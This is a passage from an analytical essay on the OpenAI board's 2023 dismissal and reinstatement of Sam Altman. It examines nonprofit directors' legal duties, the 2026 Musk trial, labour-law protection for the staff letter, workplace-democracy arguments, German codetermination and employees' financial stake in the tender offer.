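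Conflicts of interest could have removed the protection. Foley & Lardner saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally from the dismissal, unless the directors were trying to entrench themselves as a bloc. It is less clear whether directors had a personal stake in the reversal, because investors were exploring legal action. A director who voted to reinstate Altman to avoid being sued would have put her own interests ahead of the mission. No evidence has emerged that anyone did so.

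Hardly anyone could have brought the question to court in any case. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its employees and customers generally cannot sue to enforce its mission, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. A ruling about a family foundation (Delaware Courts, 2026) describes protecting the beneficiaries of charities as one of the attorney general's long-standing responsibilities. Delaware's attorney general was among those who sued a foundation's directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court case that Foley & Lardner quotes.

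An attorney general can also ask a court to settle who should run a charity. Delaware's attorney general did this with the administrator of Howard Hughes's estate in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1979). So outsiders had a proper way to challenge OpenAI's board, but they would have needed a public official to act, and the case would have taken far longer than a weekend.

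### Two reasons for the same vote

Suppose a children's hospital board dismisses its chief executive for hiding infection figures, and the nurses threaten to resign together. The board has used its judgment if it takes him back because closing the wards would hurt more children than he would, and puts someone else in charge of the infection figures. If it takes him back because its members cannot face another day of angry phone calls, it has stopped using its judgment, even though the minutes might record the same vote.

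Peregrine, Louthian and Elson make a similar distinction. They want boards to have the courage to reverse decisions that rested on mistaken impressions, bad data or missing evidence that favoured the executive. They warn that a board will almost always lose its credibility if it reverses a decision mainly because of outside pressure.

Their distinction leaves out the case that OpenAI's directors faced. The directors had learned that removing Altman might lead nearly all the company's employees to leave, but nothing to show that they had misjudged him. The threat of departures was a form of pressure and also a fact relevant to the mission. Skeet, director of leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defended the dismissal in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), but also pointed out that OpenAI could not do research or release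 anything if most of its staff quit. A board that ignored this risk would have been careless with the mission in a different way.

Delaware's courts have been strict with directors who agree in advance to give up their judgment. The *Michigan Law Review*'s case note *Corporations* describes *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), in which an agreement could send matters to an arbitrator if seven of the directors acting under it failed to agree. The court struck down the agreement for encroaching on the directors' independent judgment, since it might let an outsider or a minority dictate the board's decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1957 on other grounds, but lawyers still cite the lower court's principle.

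The rule has limits. Another of the journal's notes, *Delegation of Director's Principal Duties Insufficient to Invalidate a Voting Trust*, covers a case from the same period in which majority shareholders challenged an arrangement that denied them control of a group of companies. They argued that the directors had handed over their main duties, but the courts let the arrangement stand because nobody had shown abuse or fraud.

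The problem is sharper for charities. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), a charity's trustees had agreed in writing to fill future vacancies with people they had already named. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to enforce the agreement because trustees owe the charity their best judgment at the time a seat falls vacant. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in *Harrison v. Chapin* (1980), relying on a narrower passage about why the trustees had made the agreement.

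The US Department of Justice has urged some caution about applying company law to charities. It was considering whether the directors of RFE/RL, the nonprofit behind the broadcasters Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, could let the US president choose their successors. A Delaware legal opinion had concluded that the state's courts would extend the rule against delegating decisions to outsiders and forbid this. The Justice Department replied that nonprofits work under different laws and are organised differently.

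None of these cases involved employees threatening to leave, and the agreements in *Abercrombie* and *Chapin* bound directors before the decision arose. OpenAI's directors were still free to refuse on the Tuesday, as they had on the Sunday and the Monday. If they had promised the staff never to dismiss a chief executive without staff consent, the promise would have been much more like the one in *Chapin*, and a court would probably have refused to enforce it.

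The directors also did not have to obey a majority. In litigation over the 1989 merger of Time and Warner, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors are not obliged to follow the wishes of shareholders who hold a majority of the shares. If a majority of a company's owners cannot dictate to its board, 97 percent of a charity's staff certainly cannot. A popular leader also has no special right to stay. In *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), which Potter Anderson summarises, the same court upheld a Sudan relief charity's removal of a bishop from its board, even though the charity had carried his name for many years and the court described him as "the face of the charity".

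The directors were allowed to give way if they honestly believed that doing so was better for the mission, but not simply to make the pressure stop. There is some evidence that they did believe this, because they looked for alternatives before yielding and won concessions when they did. Directors who only wanted to end the pressure would have had little reason to do either.

The announcement of Altman's return gave no reasons, and directors can hold out for concessions after losing sight of why they are doing so. The choice of successors is the hardest part to defend. Directors may resign for personal reasons, but appointing the next board is an act of the board, and the old directors had to think each new member fit to guard the mission. Agreeing to someone because Microsoft's executives would accept that person would not have met that standard.

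### Could letting the company die serve the mission?

Peregrine and his co-authors called the directors' reported remark about destroying the company an open question that deserved more discussion among governance lawyers. Many readers of the staff letter took the remark as proof that the board was irrational. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law allowed directors to disregard the subsidiary's investors and employees in favor of humanity's interests, which are hard to ascertain.

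That doubt seems too strong. When a charity owns a business, the business's investors and employees are not the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's investors and employees had also signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. The directors were not allowed to cheat them, and the company still had to honor its contracts, but the board's duty to the mission did not require it to keep the business going for their sake.

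A charitable organisation is a means to its purpose, so charities sometimes choose to close because they have finished their work or another body can do it better. Delaware's law on charitable trusts reflects a similar idea. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, if a trust's charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical to fulfil, a court is to direct the trust to a charitable purpose instead of letting it lapse. The statute covers trusts, not corporations like OpenAI, but it shows that the law can protect a charitable purpose after the original plan for serving it has failed.

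OpenAI's Charter went further. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The founders had therefore already imagined that the mission could require OpenAI to stop competing.

For the remark to be true in November 2023, though, the directors would have had to believe that OpenAI under Altman was worse for humanity than whatever would replace it, and to think concretely about the replacement. A cancer charity that closes can give its money to another cancer charity, but OpenAI's staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, which did not have OpenAI's mission. The remark was defensible as a statement about charities in general, but weak as a plan for OpenAI at the time.

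It was also a very bad thing to say to employees without an explanation. Skeet answered the complaint by saying that the employees might not have liked the statement, "but those board members saw it that way". A board that believes its organisation may have to close to serve its purpose should be able to explain why, especially to the people who would lose their jobs.

### What a careless process costs a board

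Much of the case against the directors concerns how they acted and has little to do with Altman. Foley & Lardner noted that the dismissal came as a surprise, and that the board excluded Brockman from the discussions and appointed two interim chief executives in quick succession. The board told Microsoft minutes before it told the public, and it apparently paid no attention to the sale of employees' shares then under way. The firm wrote that all this made it doubtful that the directors had really engaged with the relevant information, as the duty of care requires. The WilmerHale inquiry later made similar criticisms.

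In the abstract of *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) call the episode a "near-disastrous crisis" in which OpenAI risked a walkout by hundreds of skilled employees. Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad legal advice for the dismissal, but governance experts told Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, that poor governance was more likely the cause.

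A board this careless has largely lost its claim to deference. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who are grossly negligent in informing themselves, and people outside the courts can apply a similar standard. When a board has explained almost nothing, its staff have no reason to assume that it knew what it was doing, and they are entitled to ask for reasons and to press it to reconsider.

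Staff do not acquire a board's authority because the board used it badly. If a judge refuses to hear a defendant's evidence, a higher court can overturn the conviction, but the defendant's friends cannot choose a new judge. The remedy for a board's careless decision is a better one, made by the same board or by replacements chosen under the organisation's rules, or in serious cases a court order. By this reasoning, the directors' poor process justified the staff letter's demand for evidence but gave much less support to its demand that every director leave.

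The board's silence after the dismissal was worse than its haste before it. A board may have good reasons to keep allegations private, including the risk of a defamation suit and promises of confidentiality to the managers who had complained. But Murati and the other executives were asking the directors to explain the decision, and the board needed those executives to carry it out. A board that intends to remove a popular chief executive has to plan how it will persuade people, because it has the legal power to dismiss him but not to make his colleagues stay.

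### Schizer's testimony and the Musk verdict

The question of what nonprofit directors owe came up in court in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit. Schizer, Musk's governance expert, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified, according to The Mendocino Voice. His opinions assumed Musk's version of the facts rather than assessing it, as expert opinions at trials often do.

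One assumed fact was that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. If he was right, a board that took such an executive back would need a way to get reliable information, because it could not trust what the executive told it.

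OpenAI's lawyer pressed Schizer on his ignorance of AI, and he answered that he did not need to know about it to know what a nonprofit board is for. The experts mostly disagreed about money. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up value in its deals with Microsoft without working out what it was getting in return. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, John Coates of Harvard Law School testified for OpenAI that the nonprofit had benefited from forming the for-profit arm, growing $60 million into $200 billion. Neither man's reported testimony dealt with a board's duty when its staff threaten to leave.

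The jury, whose verdict was advisory, did not reach any of it. On 18 May its nine members took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they stopped at the first question on the form, which was about the time limit. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust if they found the claim too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

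The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or even whether a charitable trust existed. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that none did because Musk gave his $38 million without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Nor did the verdict resolve anything about the events of November 2023, which came up at the trial mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the result "a substantive one", but he meant that Musk had held his claims back as a weapon against a competitor, which is at most a finding about Musk.

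Musk said he would appeal. Part of the case was still open, so his lawyers asked the judge for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost. She had not ruled on the request by 10 August, and a mediator had been working on the whole dispute since July. The remaining claims concern competition, as does a separate suit by Musk's companies. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the separate suit will go to trial in Texas in March 2027. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, the law professor said of the issues the jury had skipped that it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them".

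### What labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and forbids employers to punish them for it. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the Act, and federal appeals courts review its rulings. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop without permission.

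A cold workshop is plainly a working condition, but it is less clear whether the choice of boss is one. Since the 1960s the National Labor Relations Board has asked whether a manager's identity and abilities directly affect employees' job interests and their ability to do their work. If so, a protest over the manager's hiring or dismissal can count as a protest about working conditions. Appeals courts have tended to be stricter. In *Puerto Rico Food Products v. NLRB* (1980), the First Circuit required a real connection to working conditions and also asked whether the employees had protested in a reasonable way.

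In *NLRB v. Oakes Machine* (1990), the Second Circuit listed the considerations and protected workers who had complained about their company's president to its parent company. In *Bob Evans Farms v. NLRB* (1998), the Seventh Circuit sided with a restaurant whose staff had walked out over a supervisor's dismissal, because the walkout was out of proportion to the complaint. Nobody has applied these tests to the staff letter, and the results would be mixed.

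- **Did the protest start with employees or with managers?** Staff were angry from the start, but the executives had put most of the same demands to the board the day before the letter.
- **Did the employees deal directly with the person concerned?** Some did. In a company of 770 people, many probably had little contact with Altman.
- **Did his identity affect their working conditions?** The letter was about the company's work and the board's competence. It did not mention pay or hours, although the signatories might have argued that their jobs depended on him.
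- **Were the means reasonable?** Nobody had stopped work. The threat was to resign, which each of them could do anyway, and California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor.

The demand for new directors would have been the hardest to protect. In *Harrah's Lake Tahoe Resort Casino* (1992), the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect an employee who had promoted a plan for workers to buy a large part of the parent company, because he was pursuing the workers' interests as would-be owners, not as employees. A demand to replace all of a company's directors and install particular people is also an attempt to change who controls the company.

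Some signatories had no protection under the Act. It excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with authority to hire, dismiss, assign, discipline or direct other employees, or effectively to recommend such steps, using independent judgment. Any one of these powers is enough, whatever the person's job title. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out the employer's policies. Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap clearly fell outside the Act. Whether a researcher who led a small team also did depends on whether she actually directed its members and was accountable for their work.

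Peregrine and his co-authors saw the letter as "informal unionization without the actual union" and worried that it would embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards. In one respect the comparison understates what OpenAI's staff won, because an American employer must bargain with a recognised union about wages, hours and working conditions, but not about who sits on its board.

These rules determine only whether the board could lawfully have punished people for signing, which it never tried to do. In *Washington Aluminum*, the Supreme Court said it did not matter whether the machinists' walkout was reasonable. The Act would protect a foolish protest about a heater but not a vice president who risked her job to report that the board was being deceived. Whether anyone should have accepted the employees' judgment about who should run OpenAI depends on what they had at stake, what they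 knew and what they stood to gain.

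## The case for a legitimate check: employees' stake and the board's lack of accountability

About 770 people worked at OpenAI in November 2023, and apart from the three who sat on the board, none had a say in choosing its directors. Those directors could change who led the company, what it worked on and whether it survived.

The number of people who signed the staff letter, which its defenders often cite, matters only if the choice of chief executive was partly the employees' business. A referee should ignore a stadium crowd even if 97 percent of it wants a decision reversed, because the decision isn't the crowd's to make. The best reasons for thinking the choice of chief executive was partly the employees' business are that the board governed them, they had staked their careers on the company, and nobody else could correct the board's mistakes.

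### Government at work

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the case for democracy applied to companies as well as countries. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he asked why, if people should elect the governments of their states, they should not also elect the governments of the firms where they spend so much of their lives.

Dahl proposed firms in which everyone who worked there would have one vote. In larger firms, the workers would elect a board, which would probably choose and remove the top executives. Unless the firm was very large, the workers could also meet as an assembly to review the board's decisions. Votes would come with membership, and nobody could sell a share of the firm, just as citizens cannot sell a share of their country. Dahl's model was Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country.

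The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a harsher comparison in her 2015 Tanner Lectures. She said most Americans work under a government that gives nearly everyone a superior to obey, changes its orders without notice, and doesn't let people elect or remove those above them. In her comparison, the chief executive is the dictator, the board is the oligarchy that appoints him, and dismissal is exile, the usual punishment. She calls this *private government* because those in charge treat their orders and their reasons for punishing people as none of their subordinates' business.

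*Towards a Democratic Economy* (Blog of the APA, 2025) adds that firms govern people more closely than states do in one respect. A constitutional state mostly sets limits and lets people do as they like within them, whereas an employer claims the right to direct what people do.

Many philosophers reject the comparison between firms and states because it is much easier to leave a job than a country. People choose their employers, and bosses who want to keep good workers have a reason to treat them well. Anyone who stays has arguably accepted the terms. Richard Arneson thinks this voluntariness is the most important difference between the two.

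González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, responds to the objection that employees can quit by comparing two equally ruthless dictators, only one of whom lets people emigrate. That dictator's subjects are better off, but he should still answer to them. Likewise, a town still needs elections even though people can move away fairly easily. Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar point about the old law of marriage, which put a wife's property and movements under her husband's control. Easier divorce would have let some women escape, but it would not have made the law fair to the rest.

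I find these replies persuasive for most workers.

These arguments are weaker for OpenAI's staff. González-Ricoy accepts that engineers with scarce skills can restrain their bosses because they are able to leave. He compares them to the actor Gérard Depardieu, who could easily leave France because Russia had given him citizenship, and argues that rules should suit ordinary citizens and ordinary workers. But on the Monday of the letter, nearly everyone at OpenAI could leave as easily as Depardieu. Elizabeth Anderson says she is not worried about the few stars who can dictate their own contracts. Being able to leave makes the employees' claim less urgent but does not cancel it, since a rich citizen still gets a vote.

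The revolt was also odd because Elizabeth Anderson treats the chief executive as the ruler, yet OpenAI's employees were defending him against the few people who could remove him. Her argument best supports their complaint that the board had never shown them written evidence. The directors had changed who governed the staff and treated the reasons as none of the staff's business.

In a firm run as Dahl proposes, an assembly in which 738 of 770 members voted to restore the chief executive would have had the right to do so. Ferreras and Hélène Landemore wrote what González-Ricoy calls the most complete study of the comparison between firms and states. Ferreras has also proposed a firm with two chambers, one for investors and one for workers. Since both must agree, the workers would have a standing veto. The two chambers could deadlock, according to *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and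 Stakeholder Theory*.

These are proposals for changing the rules, and OpenAI had not adopted them, so they gave its employees no formal say. Similarly, someone who thinks 16-year-olds should vote cannot count their ballots until the law changes. But people without a vote have a better excuse for using other kinds of pressure than people who have one, as campaigners for women's suffrage pointed out.

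OpenAI's charitable purpose poses a harder problem. In Dahl's model, workers decide how to share out the firm's revenue, which a charity's staff cannot do because the charity exists for other people. A nonprofit's employees are like citizens when it sets their hours or monitors their email; when it pursues its mission, they are more like civil servants, who can reasonably expect a say in their working conditions but do not choose the minister. Replacing a chief executive changes the staff's working lives, which gives them a claim to be consulted, but it also changes how the organisation serves everyone else, which is why the final decision belonged to the board.

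### Careers at risk

Stakeholder theory starts from what people stand to lose. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman popularised it in *Strategic Management* (1984), arguing that managers should attend to every group that affects a company or is affected by it. By that definition almost everyone had a stake in OpenAI, so employees need a more specific claim.

The economist Margaret Blair argued in *Ownership and Control* (1995) that workers invest in a firm by learning skills that are worth less anywhere else, and that if the firm fails, they lose that investment much as shareholders lose theirs. Suppose an engineer could earn $500,000 a year at any AI company. After three years of learning OpenAI's own tools, she is worth $700,000 a year to OpenAI, which pays her $600,000. If OpenAI collapses, she loses $100,000 a year that no other employer has a reason to pay. She also can't spread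 this risk the way an investor can by putting money into 50 companies, because an engineer usually has one job.

This is a good reason for directors to listen to employees before taking a large risk with the company. It became stronger when the directors reportedly said that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, because that put every job there at risk.

But once Microsoft was ready to match her pay and hire her colleagues, she stood to lose almost none of the $100,000. The offer made the employees' threat believable, but it also removed much of the risk this argument depends on. She might still have lost the chance to work for an organisation bound to a mission, which mattered to some employees.

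Blair's later work counts against the letter. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), she and the law professor Lynn Stout argued that investors, managers and workers all do better if they hand control to a board that none of them commands, because any one group in control could take what the others have put in. On that theory, the board should weigh the employees' interests, but the employees should not be able to dictate its decisions.

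Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubt that boards will weigh those interests at all. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) examines a pledge by leading American chief executives to serve all their stakeholders. Hardly any of the companies that answered Bebchuk and Tallarita's questions had asked the board to approve the pledge, which suggests that nobody expected it to change much. They argue that directors have little incentive to help stakeholders beyond what benefits shareholders, and that a duty to everyone makes managers harder to hold to account.

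The point about incentives could support the case for OpenAI's employees, since people who cannot rely on a board's goodwill have reason to protect themselves. It applies less directly to a board that answered to no shareholders. The point about accountability weakens their case, because a chief executive who can tell his board that the staff want him to stay has a very good defence against oversight.

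### The board nobody could vote out

OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and the law offered no quick way to challenge them.

Dahl saw a similar problem in ordinary American corporations, where, he wrote, top executives typically pick the boards that are supposed to oversee them. OpenAI's board was independent enough to dismiss its chief executive, but the directors had nobody above them. That is dangerous even if directors are honest, because honest people make mistakes. If the rules give nobody the power to correct a serious mistake in time, the argument goes, the people who are able to correct it, in this case OpenAI's staff, may do so.

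This is the best argument for the letter, because it explains why employees in particular could step in and why they had to do so quickly. It also fits the facts reasonably well, since the board had acted hastily and had not given its executives the reasons they asked for.

One reply is that the founders insulated the board on purpose. We give judges secure jobs so that they can rule against powerful people, and we would be alarmed if court clerks could reverse their rulings by threatening to quit. But the comparison only partly fits OpenAI's board. Judges' independence is tolerable because they usually publish their reasons and litigants can usually appeal, while the directors wanted similar independence but explained little.

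A more damaging reply is that if a lack of accountability undermined the directors' right to decide, it undermined the employees' right too. Nobody had elected the people who drafted the letter, and the signatories owed no duty to the mission.

The argument also justifies less than the signatories asked for. It supports blocking a bad decision, as a president can veto a bill, but not making the decision that replaces it. The employees could have threatened to leave unless the board suspended the dismissal and let an outside investigator examine it. That would have corrected the board's main failing while leaving open the possibility that it was right about Altman. Instead, they demanded his return and the directors' resignations. The independent review came out of the negotiations.

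The board was the main check on Altman. If his staff can undo its decisions, only people who work for him are left to oversee him. Elizabeth Anderson observes that support for a firm's rulers tends to rise with rank, because senior people profit from the arrangement and get to command others. Several of the letter's first signers were senior executives.

### Seats on the board in Germany

Germany has for decades given workers a formal share in such decisions through *codetermination*, a legal system in which employees elect representatives to company boards. A large German company has an executive board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, monitors them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Workers' representatives sit on the supervisory board, so they help make the kind of oversight judgment that OpenAI's directors made.

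Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, set out the current rules. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones. Even with half the seats, workers have less power than shareholders, because the chair can break a tie and nearly always comes from the shareholders' side. If the board cannot elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose one and the workers' representatives choose only the deputy. Coal and steel companies have a stricter system, with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives and a neutral member.

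In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the supervisory board initially needs a two-thirds majority to dismiss an executive. If it falls short, a committee with two members each from the shareholder and employee sides has a month to propose a solution, after which a simple majority is enough. If that vote is tied, the chair gets a second vote. The law also requires an important reason for the dismissal, such as a serious breach of duty.

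Workers elect their representatives by secret ballot, and every vote counts equally. They usually vote directly, though in the largest companies they often elect delegates who vote for them. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, managers also take part, and one seat goes to a senior manager. According to a publication by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions, two or three of the workers' seats in these companies are for union representatives, whom the unions nominate and the workers or their delegates elect.

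Courts take election procedure seriously. In a ruling published on the website Gesetze Bayern (2021), a German court held that delegates had broken the election rules by voting entirely by post instead of meeting. The breach did not void the result, but it gave opponents grounds to challenge it.

Once elected, worker directors have the same rights and duties as other directors. They see the same confidential information, and they must keep it secret and act in the interests of the whole company. They can be personally liable if they break those duties. A worker director who learned why the board wanted to dismiss the chief executive could argue and vote against the dismissal, but could not make the reasons public.

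OpenAI had about 770 employees, so under German rules its workers would have had a third of the seats, or two on a board of six. The other four directors could still have outvoted them and dismissed Altman, but the staff's elected representatives would have heard the reasons beforehand and had a chance to object to the haste.

Even that may be too generous to them, because OpenAI's board ran a charity. The Codetermination Act, in the English text on worker-participation.eu (2024), exempts organisations that mainly and directly serve charitable, educational, scientific or certain other aims. OpenAI's nonprofit parent could probably have claimed this exemption, though a company selling ChatGPT subscriptions probably could not. OpenAI's workers might then have had seats on the company's board but not on the charity's, the board that dismissed Altman.

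### What worker directors change

Economists used to predict that worker directors would do serious harm. Michael Jensen and William Meckling wrote in 1979 that workers with a share of control would gradually consume the firm's assets and that investors would stop supplying capital.

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) tested the effects of giving workers board seats, using an unusually clean comparison. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, regardless of size. A reform ended this requirement for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards.

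The economists compared companies founded within two years on either side of the date. They checked that founders had not timed their paperwork to avoid the rule. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to make sure they were not just measuring the effect of a company being slightly older.

Worker directors made almost no difference to pay. The estimates ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher wages, and the data ruled out anything above about 4 percent. By comparison, American unions typically raise their members' pay by 10 to 20 percent. Companies that produced 10 percent more value per worker paid only about 0.7 percent higher wages, whether or not they had worker directors.

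The predicted flight of capital did not happen either. Companies with worker directors had more buildings and machinery, and *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) estimates that they had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital.

Studies elsewhere have mostly found small effects too. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, which raised wages slightly and productivity by more. Jäger and Schoefer also compared countries before and after ten major reforms across 14 European democracies and found no significant effect on wage growth or economic output, though those estimates are much less precise. They think the effects are small partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. An older study of the German coal and steel industries, where workers and shareholders have equal numbers of board seats,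 found wages about 6 percent higher.

The German study is good evidence against the fear that any employee seat on a board will ruin a company, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI. Most of the companies studied had fewer than 500 employees, and the economists measured pay and investment, not whether worker directors make a board better at judging its chief executive. Workers in these companies also could not overrule the rest of the board, so the study offers little evidence about a workforce that can.

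### What the staff letter lacked

| | German worker directors | The staff letter |
|---|---|---|
| How employees took part | Secret ballot | Signing by name |
| What they could choose | Rival candidates | One set of demands, to sign or not |
| What they won | A minority of seats, or half without the deciding vote | The chief executive's return and most of a new board |
| Duties of those who used the power | Care, confidentiality and loyalty to the company | None |
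| When the rules were set | Before the dispute | During it |

A secret ballot matters most when the vote concerns the boss. An employee who doubted Altman had to decide whether to leave her name off a list that her managers had already signed, knowing that he might be back within days. German rules would have let her vote against him in secret.

She also could not support only part of the letter. She might have wanted the board to explain itself, and even to resign, without wanting Altman back. A ballot could have let her vote on each question separately.

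It would be unfair to blame the employees for all of this. OpenAI's founders had given them no elected representative and no procedure for objecting, and the directors gave them very little time. Still, 770 people can hold a secret online vote in an afternoon, and the directors would have learned much more from it about what the staff wanted. The voters would still have had no duty to the mission and a financial interest in the outcome.

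## The case for capture: employees' financial interest

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were in the middle of a share sale. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly other investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, and it survived because he returned.

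Public Citizen (2024), an American consumer advocacy group, raised this seven weeks later in a letter urging California's attorney general to investigate whether he should dissolve the nonprofit. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, wrote that the staff "assuredly appreciated Altman's leadership" but also had "a material interest" in the sale. In his view, the nonprofit and the for-profit had effectively fought, and the for-profit had won.

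### Profit units and the share sale

Startups usually pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI's staff instead received "profit participation units", as Sherwood News explains. Victor and Woo describe these units in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. OpenAI negotiated the limit on each holder's return in advance.

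OpenAI had no profits to distribute in 2023, and no stock exchange listed its profit units, so employees could turn them into money only when someone offered to buy them. Companies arrange such sales through a *tender offer*, in which an outside investor buys shares or profit units from employees and other holders. The investor's valuation of the company sets the price of each unit. The company decides who may sell, holders choose by a deadline whether to sell, and the investor pays the holders rather than the company.

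OpenAI had completed one such sale earlier in 2023, at a valuation of about $29 billion. Clark reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* that Thrive agreed that autumn to lead another at $80 billion or more. The valuation soon settled at $86 billion.

Take an employee whose units were worth $1 million at the earlier price. If the number of units stays the same, their value rises in line with the company's:

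$1 million × (86 ÷ 29) = about $2.97 million.

OpenAI may have issued more units in the meantime, which would give each one a smaller share of the profits. With 10 percent more units, hers would be worth about $2.7 million.

Accounts of the sale sometimes overstate the gain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, gives the rise from $29 billion to $80 billion as "nearly 300%". The rise is actually about 176 percent, because $80 billion is 276 percent of $29 billion. At $86 billion, the rise is 197 percent.

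By Saturday 18 November the sale "hangs in the balance", in the words of Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Some outside investors considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero. The employee with $2.97 million on paper therefore faced something like this:

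| What happens to the price | Value of her units | Loss compared with the sale at $86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead as planned | $2.97 million | None |
| Buyers pay half as much | $1.48 million | $1.48 million |
| The price returns to its earlier level | $1 million | $1.97 million |
| The units become worthless | Nothing | $2.97 million |

She could not have cashed in all of this at once. After Altman's reinstatement, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Split equally among OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, since former employees and other investors could sell too. The price mattered even to people who sold nothing, because it set the value of the stock they kept.

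OpenAI then gave the staff an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell, according to the trade site HRKatha. The deal closed in February.

Suppose this employee cared only about money. Her best outcome was for Altman to return and the sale to go ahead. Her next best was to move to Microsoft, which was preparing to match unvested equity, though the units she already owned would probably have lost much of their value. The worst was to stay at a company that everyone else had left. In the staff letter, employees asked for the best outcome and threatened the board with the next best, so signing it served her financial interest. An employee who cared only about the mission and thought the directors incompetent could also have signed it.

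### How good intentions drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales set out a theory of how companies abandon their principles, a process they called *amoral drift*.

They imagine a founder who runs a "clean" company, one that gives up some profit to avoid polluting, and who sells its shares to the public. A bidder then offers to buy the shares at a higher price, planning to make the company "dirty" and more profitable. Say a shareholder owns 100 shares and the bidder offers $10 more for each, a gain of $1,000. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the pollution, so if the decision were hers alone she would refuse. But thousands of other people own shares. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that hers will decide the matter, refusing is worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way,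 and the company becomes dirty although most of them would have preferred it clean.

The directors foresee this and make the company dirty themselves to avoid losing their seats to a bidder. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit, so a company can become dirty without any bidder. Their suggested defences include shares with unequal votes, binding commitments in the company's charter, and a board modelled on a charitable foundation's. All of them take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board was a thorough version of the foundation model.

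*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but gave the same profit motive to employees and technology suppliers, who have much more power. The companies needed rare skills and enormous computing power but did not have the cash to pay for them, and banks rarely lend to startups with uncertain prospects. So they paid employees and suppliers partly with a share of future profits.

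The chapter calls such people *superstakeholders*, who supply something indispensable, such as skilled labour or computing power, and also hold a large claim on future profits. An unhappy shareholder in a private company can complain or sell, but a superstakeholder can also withhold what the company needs. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. Even traditional shareholders such as Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz had invested by buying units from employees.

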